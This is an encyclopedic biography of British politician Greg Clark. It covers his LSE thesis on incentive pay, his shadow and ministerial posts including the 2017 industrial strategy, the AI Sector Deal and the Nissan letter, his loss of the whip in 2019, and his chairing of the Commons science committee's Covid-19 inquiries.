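# Greg Clark: Conservative minister and chair of the Commons science committee

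## 1967–2010: education, early career and opposition

Greg Clark (born 28 August 1967) is a British Conservative politician who was MP for Tunbridge Wells, in Kent, from 2005 to 2024. He was Business Secretary from 2016 to 2019 and chaired the Commons science committee from 2020. Under him, the committee examined the UK's handling of Covid-19 and later held an inquiry into artificial intelligence, in which it identified twelve challenges of AI governance.

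This account of Clark's career uses a few parliamentary terms. A Secretary of State is the cabinet minister who heads a government department, and a Minister of State ranks below. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that takes evidence on government policy and publishes reports but cannot make law. The whip is membership of a party's group in Parliament, and an MP who loses it, as Clark did for eight weeks in 2019, sits as an independent. An opposition party gives some of its MPs "shadow" posts that match government jobs, and Clark held three before 2010.

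### Education and the thesis on incentive pay

Clark grew up in Middlesbrough, in north-east England, where his father was a milkman. He went to St Peter's, a Roman Catholic comprehensive in nearby South Bank, and read economics at Magdalene College, Cambridge. His first party was the Social Democratic Party (SDP), a centrist party that former Labour ministers had founded in 1981. He was president of its Cambridge student branch in 1987 and sat on the executive of its national student wing. In 1988, when most of the SDP merged with the Liberals, he joined the Conservatives.

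In 1989 he moved to the London School of Economics (LSE) for a doctorate in industrial relations. Clark's *The effectiveness of incentive payment systems* (1992) examined the practice, fashionable among British companies in the 1980s, of paying staff partly through bonuses, profit shares and company stock. Between 1980 and 1984 the proportion of private-sector workplaces with an employee share scheme rose from 13 to 23 per cent. It was still unclear whether such schemes made people work harder. Clark thought one reason was that economists and psychologists both based their models of incentive pay on a person who calculates his own advantage. Some workers fit that description better than others, so the same model might work well for one workforce and badly for another.

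In his subtitle, Clark described "individualism as a boundary condition", meaning a condition that determines where a theory applies. He hypothesised that the usual models work for people with individualistic values, who weigh up their personal gain, but work much less well for people with collectivistic values, who give more weight to the welfare of the group.

He took his model from expectancy theory, a branch of social psychology. In its standard form it reads

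W = E × I × V

where W is effort, E is the worker's belief that trying harder improves performance, I is the belief that better performance brings a reward, and V is how much the worker values that reward. Clark changed it in two ways. He dropped V, because in a workplace with a running pay system the people who most wanted extra pay turned out to be those who felt badly paid and saw little prospect of earning more, and they reported less effort. He also stopped multiplying E by I. Multiplication implies that effort collapses if either belief is missing, and Clark doubted that people reckon so strictly. Letting each belief count separately explained 29 per cent of the variation in effort, against 18 per cent for the multiplied version.

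Clark used data from a survey of 1,240 employees, from the shop floor to management, which an LSE research group had run in November 1988. They worked at fourteen companies in England and Wales, all owned by the Expamet group, that made or sold goods such as building products, metal components and security equipment. He measured effort by the employees' own reports, for instance on whether they helped fellow workers. He measured values with five questions, three about trade unions and two about "them and us" feeling between managers and staff, and split the sample at the midpoint of the resulting scale.

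| | More individualistic half | More collectivistic half |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in effort that the model explained | 37% | 18% |
| Extra effort reported by staff with a cash bonus | 0.36 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Extra effort reported by staff who owned company shares | 0.28 | 0.17 (not significant) |

The lower two rows are in standard deviations of the effort scale. The gap in the top row remained when Clark looked separately at managers and shop-floor workers, different age groups, men and women, and people with more or less schooling. He advised firms to find out which values were most common among their staff before spending money on an incentive scheme.

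The evidence on bonuses is weaker than the evidence on the model. Only 60 of the collectivistic employees had a bonus, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect among them, and the difference for share ownership fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scale also measured individualism only roughly, because it was based largely on attitudes to unions. Clark called the work basic research and wanted others to repeat it with established scales. A single survey also could not show whether bonuses suit individualists or make people more individualistic. Staff with bonuses were more individualistic than their colleagues, but staff with shares were, if anything, more collectivistic.

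### From consultancy to Parliament

Clark joined the Boston Consulting Group in 1991. The firm posted him to the United States, Mexico, South America and Iceland, according to Nuffield College's profile *Greg Clark*. In 1996 he became a special adviser, or personal political appointee, to Ian Lang, the Trade and Industry Secretary in John Major's Conservative government. That job ended when Labour won the general election of May 1997. He later became the BBC's controller of commercial policy, starting in 1999, according to the dates printed with Merrick's interview *Global warming is not on our back burner*.

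In March 2001 he became the Conservative Party's director of policy, a job he held for four years under William Hague, Iain Duncan Smith and Michael Howard. Local Government Lawyer later recalled that *Total Politics*, a paper he wrote during that time, attacked Labour for drawing too much power to the centre. He also sat on Westminster City Council from 2002 (2003 according to Merrick) until 2005 and ran its leisure and lifelong learning portfolio.

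Tunbridge Wells Conservatives chose Clark in December 2004 to succeed their retiring MP, Archie Norman. He won the seat on 5 May 2005 with 49.6 per cent of the vote and a majority of 9,988, while the party lost its third general election in a row. That July he joined his first committee, the Public Accounts Committee, which checks how government departments spend their money. He served on it for two years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page.

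### Toynbee, Churchill and relative poverty

David Cameron, who became leader in December 2005, wanted a gentler image for the party. On 7 November 2006 he made Clark shadow minister for charities, voluntary bodies and social enterprise. About two weeks later *The Guardian* led its front page with Clark's views on poverty.

Clark had written two papers with Peter Franklin for a policy group on social justice that Duncan Smith chaired. Conservatives had traditionally worried only about absolute poverty, which means going without basics such as food and shelter. People are in relative poverty when they have too little to share in the ordinary life of their society, and the usual measure counts households below 60 per cent of the median income. In BBC News' *Toynbee not Churchill, Tory says* (2006), Clark called it a "terrible mistake" that earlier Conservative governments had ignored the rise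 in relative poverty.

Clark's choice of metaphor caught the headlines. Winston Churchill had pictured society as a ladder that all may climb, with a net to catch those who fall. Clark objected that the net hung at the very bottom, just above hunger and homelessness. He preferred the image of a caravan crossing a desert, from *Hard Work*, a book by the left-wing *Guardian* columnist Polly Toynbee. *The Independent* recalled that she had asked how far the rear could fall behind the front before they were no longer travelling together.

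Toynbee told the BBC that this was a "really radical move". Cameron endorsed the idea in a lecture on 24 November, promising that the party "recognises, will measure and will act on relative poverty".

Plenty of Conservatives disliked it. In *I'm sorry, but this is a laughable idea*, Anderson (2006) spent much of his column insulting Toynbee, but he accepted that growth does not lift everyone and that Churchill's safety net had not been enough. He blamed the collapse of the family, which he thought the wider economy did little to affect. On this view, the gap between rich and poor hardly matters, and the remedy he proposed was local charity and self-help.

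Other critics objected to the measure itself. In *Relative vs. Absolute Poverty* (2006), a conservative blogger at Sinclair's Musings imagined a depression that cut every income by 10 per cent. Everybody would be worse off, yet relative poverty would not rise, because the poverty line would fall along with incomes. Clark had cited Adam Smith, who wrote that a labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had managed without linen. Smith's example shows that necessities change with custom, but not that poverty is a fraction of median income. The blogger pointed out that Smith's standard was a changing basket of goods. Prowse, a development researcher, came to much the same view in *The poverty and inequality debate in the UK* (2007). He wrote that Smith's shirt fits the sociologist Peter Townsend's idea of relative deprivation,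 meaning the lack of the diet, amenities and activities customary in one's society. Prowse also noticed that a caravan can break up because the leaders race ahead. In that case great wealth is part of the problem, which Clark and Franklin accepted only by implication.

Clark had also calculated that more people were living below 40 per cent of median income than when Labour took office, even though the total below 60 per cent had fallen. In *Toynbee is wrong on poverty*, Rentoul (2006) knew of no other research to support this and thought the figure cleverly selected. He cited official figures showing that post-tax income was more evenly spread in 2004/05 than at any time since 1987. Both claims can be true, since the very poorest can fall behind while the overall gap narrows, but Rentoul's figures do count against Cameron's broader claim that Labour had failed.

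Clark argued that the idea was already conservative. He traced it to Smith and to Benjamin Disraeli's "One Nation", and said he made "no apology for wanting a society that holds together". He also gave a tactical reason, which was that by ignoring relative poverty the party had let the left dominate the subject for a generation.

In office, Cameron's government moved away from his pledge. By June 2012 it was consulting on a new measure of child poverty. Eaton (2012), in *How Cameron changed his tune on child poverty*, attributed the consultation to the government's failure to reduce poverty on the old measure.

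In *The only way is up*, a 2007 article for *The Spectator*, Clark argued that someone born into the poorest quarter of society fifty years earlier had a better chance of rising than a young person did in 2007. From July 2007 he was a shadow minister for the Cabinet Office, where his interests included reform of the voluntary sector.

### Shadow energy and climate secretary

When Gordon Brown's Labour government created a Department of Energy and Climate Change in October 2008, Cameron promoted Clark to the shadow cabinet to oppose its first Secretary of State, Ed Miliband. Clark was responsible for two policy papers, *The Low Carbon Economy* and *Rebuilding Security*, and by the autumn of 2009 he had a fairly full programme to describe to Merrick:

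- smart meters across the country by 2017, three years before Labour's deadline
- an inquiry by the Competition Commission into why the six big energy companies' bills stayed so high
- bills that told households in plain terms how to save energy and money
- carbon capture and storage, which traps the carbon dioxide from burning coal, paid for out of the emissions-trading scheme
- high-speed rail, and no third runway at Heathrow

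The most distinctive proposal was the Green Deal, which Clark explained in *You Ask The Questions* (2009), a set of answers to readers of *The Independent*. Insulating a draughty house saves money in the long run, but many families cannot afford the upfront cost. Under the scheme, every household could have up to £6,500 of energy-efficiency work done immediately and pay for it later from part of the savings on its bills.

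Just after climate researchers' emails were leaked from the University of East Anglia, a reader asked Clark whether they proved that scientists crushed dissent. Clark called the leak deeply concerning, but said that knowledge of climate change rested on the work of thousands of scientists, not on one set of emails. He then argued for action in terms of risk, saying that good policy guards against unacceptable dangers and brings other benefits, such as secure energy supplies, whatever the climate does. Doubters could accept this argument without conceding much, which was useful in his party.

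It was unclear how far the party supported him. Merrick pointed out that Cameron had just published ten key pledges without mentioning the environment; Clark insisted that it was "absolutely" a priority. In a BBC election debate in April 2010, the presenter put to Clark a survey of 250 leading Conservative candidates, who had ranked cutting Britain's carbon footprint last of 19 priorities. In *Greg Clark's carcrash TV on Tory climate scepticism*, a post on a left-leaning site, Straw (2010) judged that Clark failed to answer.

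The Conservatives fell short of a majority in the election that May and formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats. The energy department went to a Liberal Democrat, Chris Huhne. Clark became Minister of State for Decentralisation, which gave him a chance to act on what he had written in *Total Politics*.

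## 2010–2019: from decentralisation minister to Business Secretary

Clark was a minister for nine years without a break, under David Cameron and then Theresa May. The dates in this table come from UK Parliament.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Minister of State for Decentralisation (from July 2011 also for Cities) | May 2010 – September 2012 |
| Financial Secretary to the Treasury | September 2012 – October 2013 |
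| Minister of State, Cabinet Office | October 2013 – March 2015 |
| Minister of State for Universities and Science | July 2014 – May 2015 |
| Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government | May 2015 – July 2016 |
| Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | July 2016 – July 2019 |

Clark kept responsibility for cities when he moved to the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the science brief, so two of the posts overlap.

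### Localism and the planning framework

Clark's first major task was the Localism Bill, which became law in November 2011. Under Labour, regional plans had set targets for how many homes each area should build. The coalition scrapped these plans and let neighbourhoods draw up their own. Clark told Building, a construction magazine, that ending the regional plans was "one of the proudest things we've been able to do".

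Clark thought people fought new housing because it was imposed on them and they got nothing out of it. The Bill would give them a say, and two payments, the New Homes Bonus and a levy on developers, would bring the local area an average of £25,000 for every home built. Neighbourhoods could not use their new plans to reduce development. Builders were still nervous because councils had dropped plans for 216,000 homes after Clark took office. He thought it was too early to judge, and pointed out that Labour's targets had ended in the lowest peacetime house-building since 1923.

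He then rewrote national planning policy, which had grown to more than 1,000 pages in 44 documents, as a single document of about 50 pages. The new document centred on a "presumption in favour of sustainable development". In *National Planning Policy Framework*, his statement to MPs of 27 March 2012, Clark said this meant that development should go ahead unless approving it would be "against our collective interest".

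The draft caused uproar in the summer of 2011. Clark called the National Trust's warnings about the green belt "risible". The Trust replied that its main fear was for "everyday places" with no special protection (Beament, 2011, *National Trust hits back in planning law row*). He also angered countryside campaigners by describing opponents of the reforms as "nihilistic", according to Kent Online's *Heavyweights clash over housing shortage plans*. In *Avoiding wheezes and whims*, Clark later remembered appearing on the front page of the *Daily Telegraph* "day in, day out" that September. His own party was also split, with a narrow majority of members opposing the plans in a ConservativeHome poll cited by Montgomerie (2011).

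Clark accepted, wholly or partly, 30 of the 35 recommendations a Commons committee made on the draft. The final version recognised the "intrinsic value and beauty" of ordinary countryside and told councils to encourage building on previously used land. It also made clear that the presumption could not override protections for the green belt and national parks.

Critics accused him of hypocrisy for promoting house-building in office after firmly resisting it in opposition. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported the wider charge that ministers refused to support developments in their own constituencies while working closely with property developers. Clark had reportedly emailed the British Property Federation, urging it to lobby Cameron over the reforms.

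Clark had told Building magazine that he was pro-development and that central targets had themselves stirred up resistance to new homes. On that view, he could oppose Labour's targets and still want more houses. The argument fits the Localism Act better than the planning framework. By 2012 only about half of councils had adopted a local plan, and where a council had none, the framework's presumption in favour of sustainable development gave developers a national rule to rely on against local objections.

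### City deals

Clark's work on cities also aimed to shift power away from London. Normally a government department designs a spending programme and councils apply for a share. In a city deal, the councils of one urban area, usually with local businesses and universities, propose their own package of projects and negotiate it with ministers. Both sides then sign an agreement that commits them to provide money or hand over powers.

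The local councils, the Welsh government and the UK government agreed a £1.2 billion deal for the Cardiff area. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* describes one project within it, a plant for compound semiconductors, which are materials used in high-performance chips. IQE, a local manufacturer, planned to invest £38 million and develop the plant with Cardiff University.

Clark extended the method to the rest of England through "growth deals" with 39 local enterprise partnerships, which are boards of business and council leaders. By October 2014 he had allocated half of the £12 billion available for these deals. In the devolution deals that followed, groups of councils formed combined authorities under elected mayors. SCI, an industrial chemistry society that Clark now chairs, credits him with the city and devolution deals that set up such authorities for half of England's population.

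### Science minister

Clark replaced David Willetts, whom scientists had liked, as universities and science minister in July 2014. A row about homeopathy broke out within a day. In 2007 Clark had been one of 206 MPs who signed an early day motion, a statement that MPs rarely debate, in support of the NHS's homeopathic hospitals. HuffPost's *Science Minister Greg Clark 'Supports Homeopathy'* quoted the motion's description of the hospitals as "valuable national assets" and its claim that complementary medicine could offer "clinically-effective" treatment for conditions such as eczema and depression.

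David Colquhoun, a pharmacologist at University College London, told Times Higher Education that it would be absurd for a science minister to take homeopathy seriously. He hoped Clark had signed "unthinkingly to please a constituent". The magazine also named other signatories, including the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, and Phil Willis, who chaired the Commons science committee at the time.

Clark replied that he had signed the motion because he was concerned about losing local NHS services, not to endorse homeopathy. This is believable, because he had campaigned to save a threatened homeopathic hospital in Tunbridge Wells. But the motion also made a medical claim. Asked whether it mattered that he was not a scientist, he cited his doctorate. "You can't be a PhD without being an empiricist," he said in BBC News' *Greg Clark promises continuity on science*.

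That October he gave evidence to the Science and Technology Committee, which he would later chair. Its transcript, *Work of the Minister of State for Universities, Science and Cities* (2014), records that he promised continuity with Willetts, declined to state the second law of thermodynamics and, under questioning, announced a £97 million supercomputer for the Met Office in Exeter. When one MP asked whether he was now a part-time science minister, Clark said that his two jobs were "two sides of the same coin", since universities and research parks were already prominent in the growth deals. Another MP complained that research money outside the universities went disproportionately to London, Oxford and Cambridge. Clark wanted to keep funding excellence and expected other cities to win more by competing for it.

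His ten-year strategy for science and innovation came out in December 2014. He had wanted it to outlast the coming election and to leave room for technologies nobody had yet identified. In May 2015 Cameron won a majority and promoted him to the cabinet as Communities Secretary.

### The 2017 industrial strategy

Cameron resigned after the country voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union (EU). Theresa May, his successor, put Clark in charge of the new Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). Clark had voted Remain, according to CaSE, a group that campaigns for science and engineering.

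In November 2017 Clark published his industrial strategy, a long-term government plan to support chosen technologies, sectors and places. It aimed to raise productivity, and with it pay, across the country. The strategy had policies for each of five "foundations" of productivity: ideas, people, infrastructure, the business environment and places. Those for people included an extra £406 million for maths, digital and technical education, and those for places included a £1.7 billion fund for transport within city regions.

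On top of these came four "grand challenges", global changes from which Britain hoped to profit:

- artificial intelligence (AI) and data
- the future of mobility, meaning new ways of moving people and goods
- clean growth
- the ageing society

The government put £725 million into new programmes of an Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, which businesses and researchers could compete for.

The strategy also set a target of raising research and development spending to 2.4 per cent of GDP by 2027 and 3 per cent in the longer term. The target covered private as well as public spending, so ministers could not meet it by themselves. They planned to raise public investment from about £9.5 billion in 2016–17 to £12.5 billion in 2021–22, and increased a tax credit for company research from 11 to 12 per cent.

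Finally, the strategy included sector deals, in which the government and an industry each made commitments to raise that industry's productivity. They resembled Clark's earlier deals with cities. The first four covered life sciences, construction, AI and the car industry. An independent council was to check progress, but Boris Johnson's government dropped the strategy in 2021.

### The AI Sector Deal

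The AI deal, published in April 2018, followed a review of the industry by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who later ran AI at Facebook. The announced total was up to £950 million, of which about £603 million was new money, some of it from companies and universities, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The total did not include a further £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles.

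The main measures were:

- £93 million for robots and AI in dangerous settings such as nuclear sites and deep mines
- up to £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance, and another £20 million to help technology firms improve public services
- 200 extra doctoral places a year by 2020–21, with at least 1,000 government-supported places at any one time by 2025
- master's courses paid for by industry, starting with 200 students a year
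- twice as many "exceptional talent" visas, 2,000 a year, for people in science, technology and the arts
- work on "data trusts", arrangements that set out who may use shared data and on what terms
- an AI Council of outside experts, an Office for AI within government and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The deal was above all a plan for growth. In a joint foreword, Clark and his co-signatories warned that other countries would seize the advantage if Britain chose to "wait and see". They left most questions about harm to the new ethics centre, but also promised guidance on how to explain decisions made with AI.

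The government delivered much of what the deal promised. Its *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* lists 16 new doctoral training centres, funded with up to £100 million and meant to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, which matches the promised 200 a year. It also lists £46 million for research fellowships and an AI Council that published a roadmap in January 2021. These are mostly things the government set up or paid for, and they don't show how much the deal improved productivity, which was the purpose of the whole strategy.

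### The Nissan letter

While he was drawing up the strategy, Clark was trying to keep Britain's largest car plant. Nissan employed about 7,000 people in Sunderland, and suppliers employed roughly another 35,000. The Qashqai made up more than half of the plant's output, and in July 2016, just after the referendum, the company was about to give the next version to a factory elsewhere in Europe. It was mainly worried about losing easy access to the EU market.

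On 21 October, in *Letter from BEIS Secretary of State to Carlos Ghosn October 2016*, Clark offered Nissan's chief executive support that could reach £80 million for skills, research and innovation. The support depended on independent assessors approving each business case and on Nissan building both the Qashqai and a second model, the X-Trail, in Sunderland. On Brexit, he wrote that it would be a "critical priority" to see that carmakers' trade with the EU was "not adversely affected". Six days later Nissan announced that it would build both cars there, with 741 new jobs.

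Clark told MPs on 31 October that he had given Nissan four assurances. The government would keep supporting the car industry's competitiveness, help more suppliers to set up in Britain, back research into low-emission vehicles, and seek unimpeded trade with the EU. Labour's spokesman doubted that a company would risk so much on good intentions and demanded three times, "Show us the letter". The Scottish National Party (SNP) asked what taxpayers would owe if the EU imposed tariffs. The debate is in Street Guide's *Nissan* (2016).

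Clark refused to publish the letter, arguing that companies would stop sharing their plans with ministers if competitors might read them. In February 2017 he promised to release it once it was no longer commercially confidential. The Labour MP Kinnock asked in *My question to the Secretary of State* whether that meant 2017, 2018, 2019 "or sometime thereafter".

On 3 February 2019, Nissan announced that it would make the X-Trail only in Japan. The existing jobs in Sunderland were safe, but the 741 extra jobs would not be created. The company now planned to invest more in the plant than it had intended in 2016, largely for petrol and plug-in hybrid models. The government had offered Nissan £61 million in grants in June 2018, on the basis that it would build both the Qashqai and the X-Trail in Sunderland, and Clark said the company would have to apply again.

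CNN (2019) recalled the long-standing suspicion of a special deal. The letter contains no promise to compensate Nissan for tariffs, which had been the most serious suspicion. Clark told the House that it set out "exactly what I told the House in October 2016". This was true of the four assurances, but his opening statement that day had not mentioned the £80 million or the condition about the two models. Nicky Morgan, a fellow Conservative who chaired the Treasury Committee, complained that he had released the letter only after the press obtained it.

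### The case against no deal

By then Clark was the cabinet's most open opponent of leaving the EU without an agreement. A no-deal exit would have imposed tariffs and customs checks overnight on trade between Britain and its largest market. Carmakers were especially exposed, because parts cross the Channel repeatedly and factories hold little stock. In May 2018 Clark warned that 3,500 jobs could be lost if Britain got an inadequate customs arrangement. In January 2019 he hinted that he might resign over no deal.

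He also argued that the damage would start before the leaving date, then 29 March 2019. Ships take about six weeks to reach Japan. He told a House of Commons committee in February that an exporter loading one in the middle of that month would not know what terms would apply when the goods arrived.

He proposed voting for May's deal, which offered a transition period and aimed for trade without tariffs or quotas. In the debate on the X-Trail, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 4th February 2019* (2019), he quoted Ford, Toyota and Aston Martin in support. An SNP member objected that the same companies thought any deal was worse than staying in the EU. Clark's quotations did not rebut this objection, because the companies were comparing May's deal with no deal.

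Brexiteers thought his warnings were false alarms. Jacob Rees-Mogg called the warning about 3,500 jobs a revival of "project fear", the Leave campaign's name for Remainers' economic predictions before the referendum. In the X-Trail debate John Redwood, another Brexiteer, blamed the fall in diesel car sales on higher vehicle taxes, tighter car loans and regulation.

Nissan's change of plan for the X-Trail is weak evidence for either side. PoliticsHome reported that Clark called it a "warning sign" against no deal, but he also told MPs that the company had acted on "broader business grounds". Nissan gave business reasons too, but added that uncertainty about Brexit was "not helping". Labour's Rebecca Long Bailey pointed to a new trade agreement under which the EU would gradually remove tariffs on cars from Japan, which made Sunderland less necessary as a route into Europe.

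### Net zero, a strike and dismissal

In June 2019, in the last weeks of May's government, Parliament amended the Climate Change Act 2008 to require Britain to reach net zero by 2050, meaning that it may emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes from the atmosphere. The Act had previously required an 80 per cent cut from 1990 levels by the same year. SCI credits Clark with "proposing and enacting" the commitment. He was certainly central to it as head of the department responsible for climate policy, but SCI's profile of him is likely to be generous because he chairs the organisation.

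Clark was also the minister responsible for workers' rights, so a pay dispute at his department's London headquarters was awkward for him. Outsourced staff there were reportedly earning less than the London living wage, a voluntary rate based on the cost of living in the capital. They voted in December 2018 to strike and walked out for 26 hours in February 2019.

Boris Johnson became Prime Minister on 24 July 2019, promising to leave the EU by the end of October with or without a deal. He removed Clark the same day, and within six weeks Clark voted against him to stop a no-deal exit.

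## 2019–2023: the lost whip, the science committee and its new name

### Losing and regaining the whip

On 3 September 2019 MPs voted to take control of the Commons timetable from the government to pass a law against leaving the EU without a deal. The law would force Boris Johnson to ask Brussels for more time, which he had sworn never to do. Clark and 20 other Conservatives voted for the plan, and the government lost by 328 votes to 301, according to DW's *UK lawmakers vote to seize Brexit agenda* (2019).

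Johnson took the whip from all 21. They included two former chancellors, Kenneth Clarke and Philip Hammond, and Winston Churchill's grandson, Nicholas Soames, according to PoliticsHome's *Twenty-one Tory rebels lose party whip*. The punishment was unusually harsh, since only 20 Conservative MPs had lost the whip in the previous forty years, according to The Conversation's *Boris Johnson's move to purge 21 no-deal Brexit rebels*.

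Ten of the rebels, including Clark, got the whip back on 29 October after a meeting with Johnson, ITV News reported in *Whip restored to 10 Conservative MPs who rebelled against government over Brexit* (2019). By then Johnson had agreed his own deal with the EU. Balls noted in *10 Tory rebels have the whip restored* that the ten had backed Johnson's timetable for passing the deal and opposed an amendment that delayed its approval. This was consistent with Clark's earlier support for Theresa May's deal. That evening MPs agreed to hold an election on 12 December. The restored whip allowed Clark to stand as a Conservative, and he kept his seat.

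### How Clark became chair

Party managers used to choose the chairs of select committees. In 2010, after a scandal over MPs' expenses, the Commons gave the choice to all MPs, as Holden Bates, McKay and Goodwin (2020), in *Bedding Down, Treading Water and Taking Two Steps Forward*, recount. UK Parliament's *Election of House of Commons Select Committee Chairs* lists the steps:

1. The Commons shares out the chairs among the parties according to their strength in the House.
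2. Only MPs from the party that holds a chair can stand for it. Each candidate needs signatures from 15 of that party's MPs, or a tenth of them if that is fewer.
3. MPs of all parties vote in a secret ballot and rank the candidates. If nobody wins more than half of the first preferences, the last-placed candidate drops out and those votes move to the voters' next choices. This continues until someone has a majority.
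4. A candidate with no opponent wins without a ballot.

Norman Lamb, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the science committee until he left Parliament in 2019. The chair then passed to the Conservatives after they won the December election, according to Utility Week's *Reeves retains chair of BEIS Committee*. Clark's only opponent was Stephen Metcalfe, a fellow Conservative who had chaired the committee before. MPs submitted 586 ballot papers in the committee elections of 29 January 2020, and the Speaker announced that Clark had won (Parallel Parliament's *Speaker's Statement* (2020)).

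The science minister, Chris Skidmore, had worked under Clark at BEIS and said he looked forward to being "suitably grilled by my old boss" (Research Professional News, 2020). Prospect's *New select committee chairs* (2020) was more doubtful about former ministers in these jobs. Clark and Jeremy Hunt, the new chair of the Health and Social Care Committee, would have to examine departments they had recently run, and might have to challenge their own decisions.

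Clark wanted the committee to pay attention to the social sciences, arts and humanities, and to meet in places where research is done, according to Research Professional News' *New chair of Science and Technology Select Committee wants to take meetings*. The pandemic disrupted these plans. The Commons appointed the other members on 2 March, and eight days later they attended a private briefing on the new coronavirus.

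### The January 2021 report on scientific advice

The committee opened its Covid-19 inquiry on 20 March 2020, three days before the first national lockdown. Its members wanted to question people while they were still making decisions, so that later inquiries would not have to rely on memory and hindsight. They held 15 public sessions between 25 March and 3 November and heard from more than 50 witnesses, including the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock; the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance; and the chief medical officers of all four UK nations. In May, Clark sent Johnson early recommendations.

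The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19*, published on 8 January 2021, concentrated on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel drawn largely from universities that the government calls together in a crisis. Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired it jointly. SAGE was designed for short emergencies, but by early November 2020 it had already met 64 times.

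The MPs accepted that ministers had been serious about taking scientific advice and had generally followed it. Even so, Vallance had told them that the outcome in the UK had "not been good". They found several weaknesses in how the system worked:

- The government did not at first disclose who sat on SAGE or which papers its advice relied on.
- SAGE leaned heavily on epidemiological modelling in the early weeks, when there was little real data. The people assessing the effects of restrictions on jobs, schooling and mental health were much less visible.
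- A shortage of tests meant that for a time only hospital patients could get one, so scientists had little idea where the virus was spreading. The national infection survey did not start until May.
- Hancock had set a target for the number of daily tests without a scientific plan of how many the country needed.

In Future Care Capital's *MPs call for openness on government response to COVID pandemic* (2021), Clark said that SAGE had begun with "too little transparency" but had improved by publishing its membership, minutes and papers. He wanted the same openness from the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which the government had set up in June 2020 to track infections and respond to local outbreaks.

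The government had two months to reply, according to the committee's summary, *The covid-19 pandemic* (2021). It took four months, publishing its response on 14 May.

### The joint report of October 2021

In October 2020 the science committee had joined Hunt's health committee in a wider inquiry. They held 11 more sessions, again with over 50 witnesses, and also used evidence from their separate inquiries. The best-known witness was Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser. He told the MPs that tens of thousands of people had died unnecessarily and described chaos in Downing Street, as reported in PoliticsHome's *Bereaved Covid-19 Families Say It's "Painful and Bleak" Listening To Cummings' Evidence*.

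The House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee and Science and Technology Committee published their joint report, *Coronavirus*, on 12 October 2021. The two committees had 22 members from three parties.

The UK had planned for the wrong disease. In its 2017 public risk register, the government estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu could kill up to 100 people. By the time the MPs reported, more than 150,000 had died of Covid-19. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer, told them that British experts "really did not believe" that another disease like SARS would reach the country from Asia.

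SAGE first met on 22 January 2020, but the full lockdown came only on 23 March. The MPs found that the delay was deliberate. Scientific advisers had proposed bringing in restrictions gradually, and all four UK governments had agreed. They aimed to slow the virus so that hospitals could cope, because almost everyone involved thought it could not be stopped. The MPs thought it an overstatement to say the government was trying to infect people to build up immunity, but in practice its policy accepted widespread infection. They called the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing, and the advice behind them, "one of the most important public health failures" the UK had ever experienced.

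Neil Ferguson, an epidemiological modeller and former member of SAGE, had estimated in evidence to Clark's committee in June 2020, during the first wave, that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the death toll. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, thought the committees' conclusion "too simplistic". He said experts disagreed about how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved, and that the MPs had not looked closely at the harm lockdowns do.

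The main scientific argument for waiting was that suppressing the virus completely would only lead to a second peak. SAGE was unanimous about this on 13 March. Infections did come back that autumn, but the committees made the good point that a delay still saves lives if people use the time to develop vaccines, treatments and a working testing system.

The MPs were less sure about the autumn, when ministers rejected SAGE's recommendation of a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the spread. They could not tell whether it would have prevented the second national lockdown, because a more infectious variant may already have been common. Wales tried a circuit breaker and still needed further restrictions in December.

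The UK was one of the first countries to develop a test for Covid-19, in January 2020, but it stopped community testing that spring. Ministers and advisers had treated the shortage of tests as unavoidable for too long. NHS Test and Trace, the service meant to find infected people and their contacts, started only when there were 2,000 new infections a day. It was run centrally and at first made poor use of university laboratories and local public health teams. The MPs judged its performance "slow, uncertain, and often chaotic" and concluded that it had failed to prevent more lockdowns, which was its stated aim.

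They judged Hancock's target of 100,000 tests a day less harshly than Clark's committee had in January. They now thought it had been important in forcing the system to expand, although that should not have taken a minister's personal initiative. Both judgements can be right, since the target had little science behind it but still prompted people to act.

The shortage also did great damage in care homes. Hospitals discharged patients to them without adequate testing or isolation, and untested staff brought the virus in from outside. The MPs concluded that together these led to many thousands of avoidable deaths.

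The committees called the vaccination programme one of the most effective initiatives in the history of British science and public administration. By September 2021 more than 80 per cent of adults had had both doses. The MPs credited the government's early funding of vaccine research and its decision to put buying and development in the hands of a Vaccine Taskforce outside the health department, led by the investor Kate Bingham. They also credited regulators for reviewing trial results as they came in, and officials for lengthening the gap between doses so that more people could have a first one quickly.

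The MPs also praised ministers for speeding up a vaccine manufacturing centre "proposed in the Industrial Strategy". Clark had published that strategy, so he was chairing an inquiry that praised his own policy. Hunt, by contrast, had been Health Secretary from 2012 to 2018, when much of the planning for flu took place, and he admitted that he had been part of the groupthink (The National's *Mistakes and important failures in UK Covid response cost lives, report finds* (2021)).

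Much of the committees' advice to government aimed to make it easier to disagree with official scientists. The committees wanted experts from abroad and from other fields to challenge SAGE regularly. They also wanted SAGE's advice published within 24 hours of being given, or of the policy being decided if that was later, and its minutes and papers published within 48 hours of a meeting. This went much further than the openness Clark had welcomed in January.

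### Bereaved families and other critics

Clark and Hunt introduced the report together. "The UK response has combined some big achievements with some big mistakes," they said in Research Professional News' *Parliamentarians detail failings of scientific advice*.

The MPs wrote that the success of the vaccines "redeemed many of the persistent failings" elsewhere, which infuriated the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice. Its spokesperson, Hannah Brady, took this to mean that the vaccines had redeemed 150,000 deaths. She called the report "laughable" and said the committee had refused to speak to any bereaved families (Stephens, 2021, *Bereaved families attack Covid report for suggesting vaccines 'redeemed' 150,000 deaths*).

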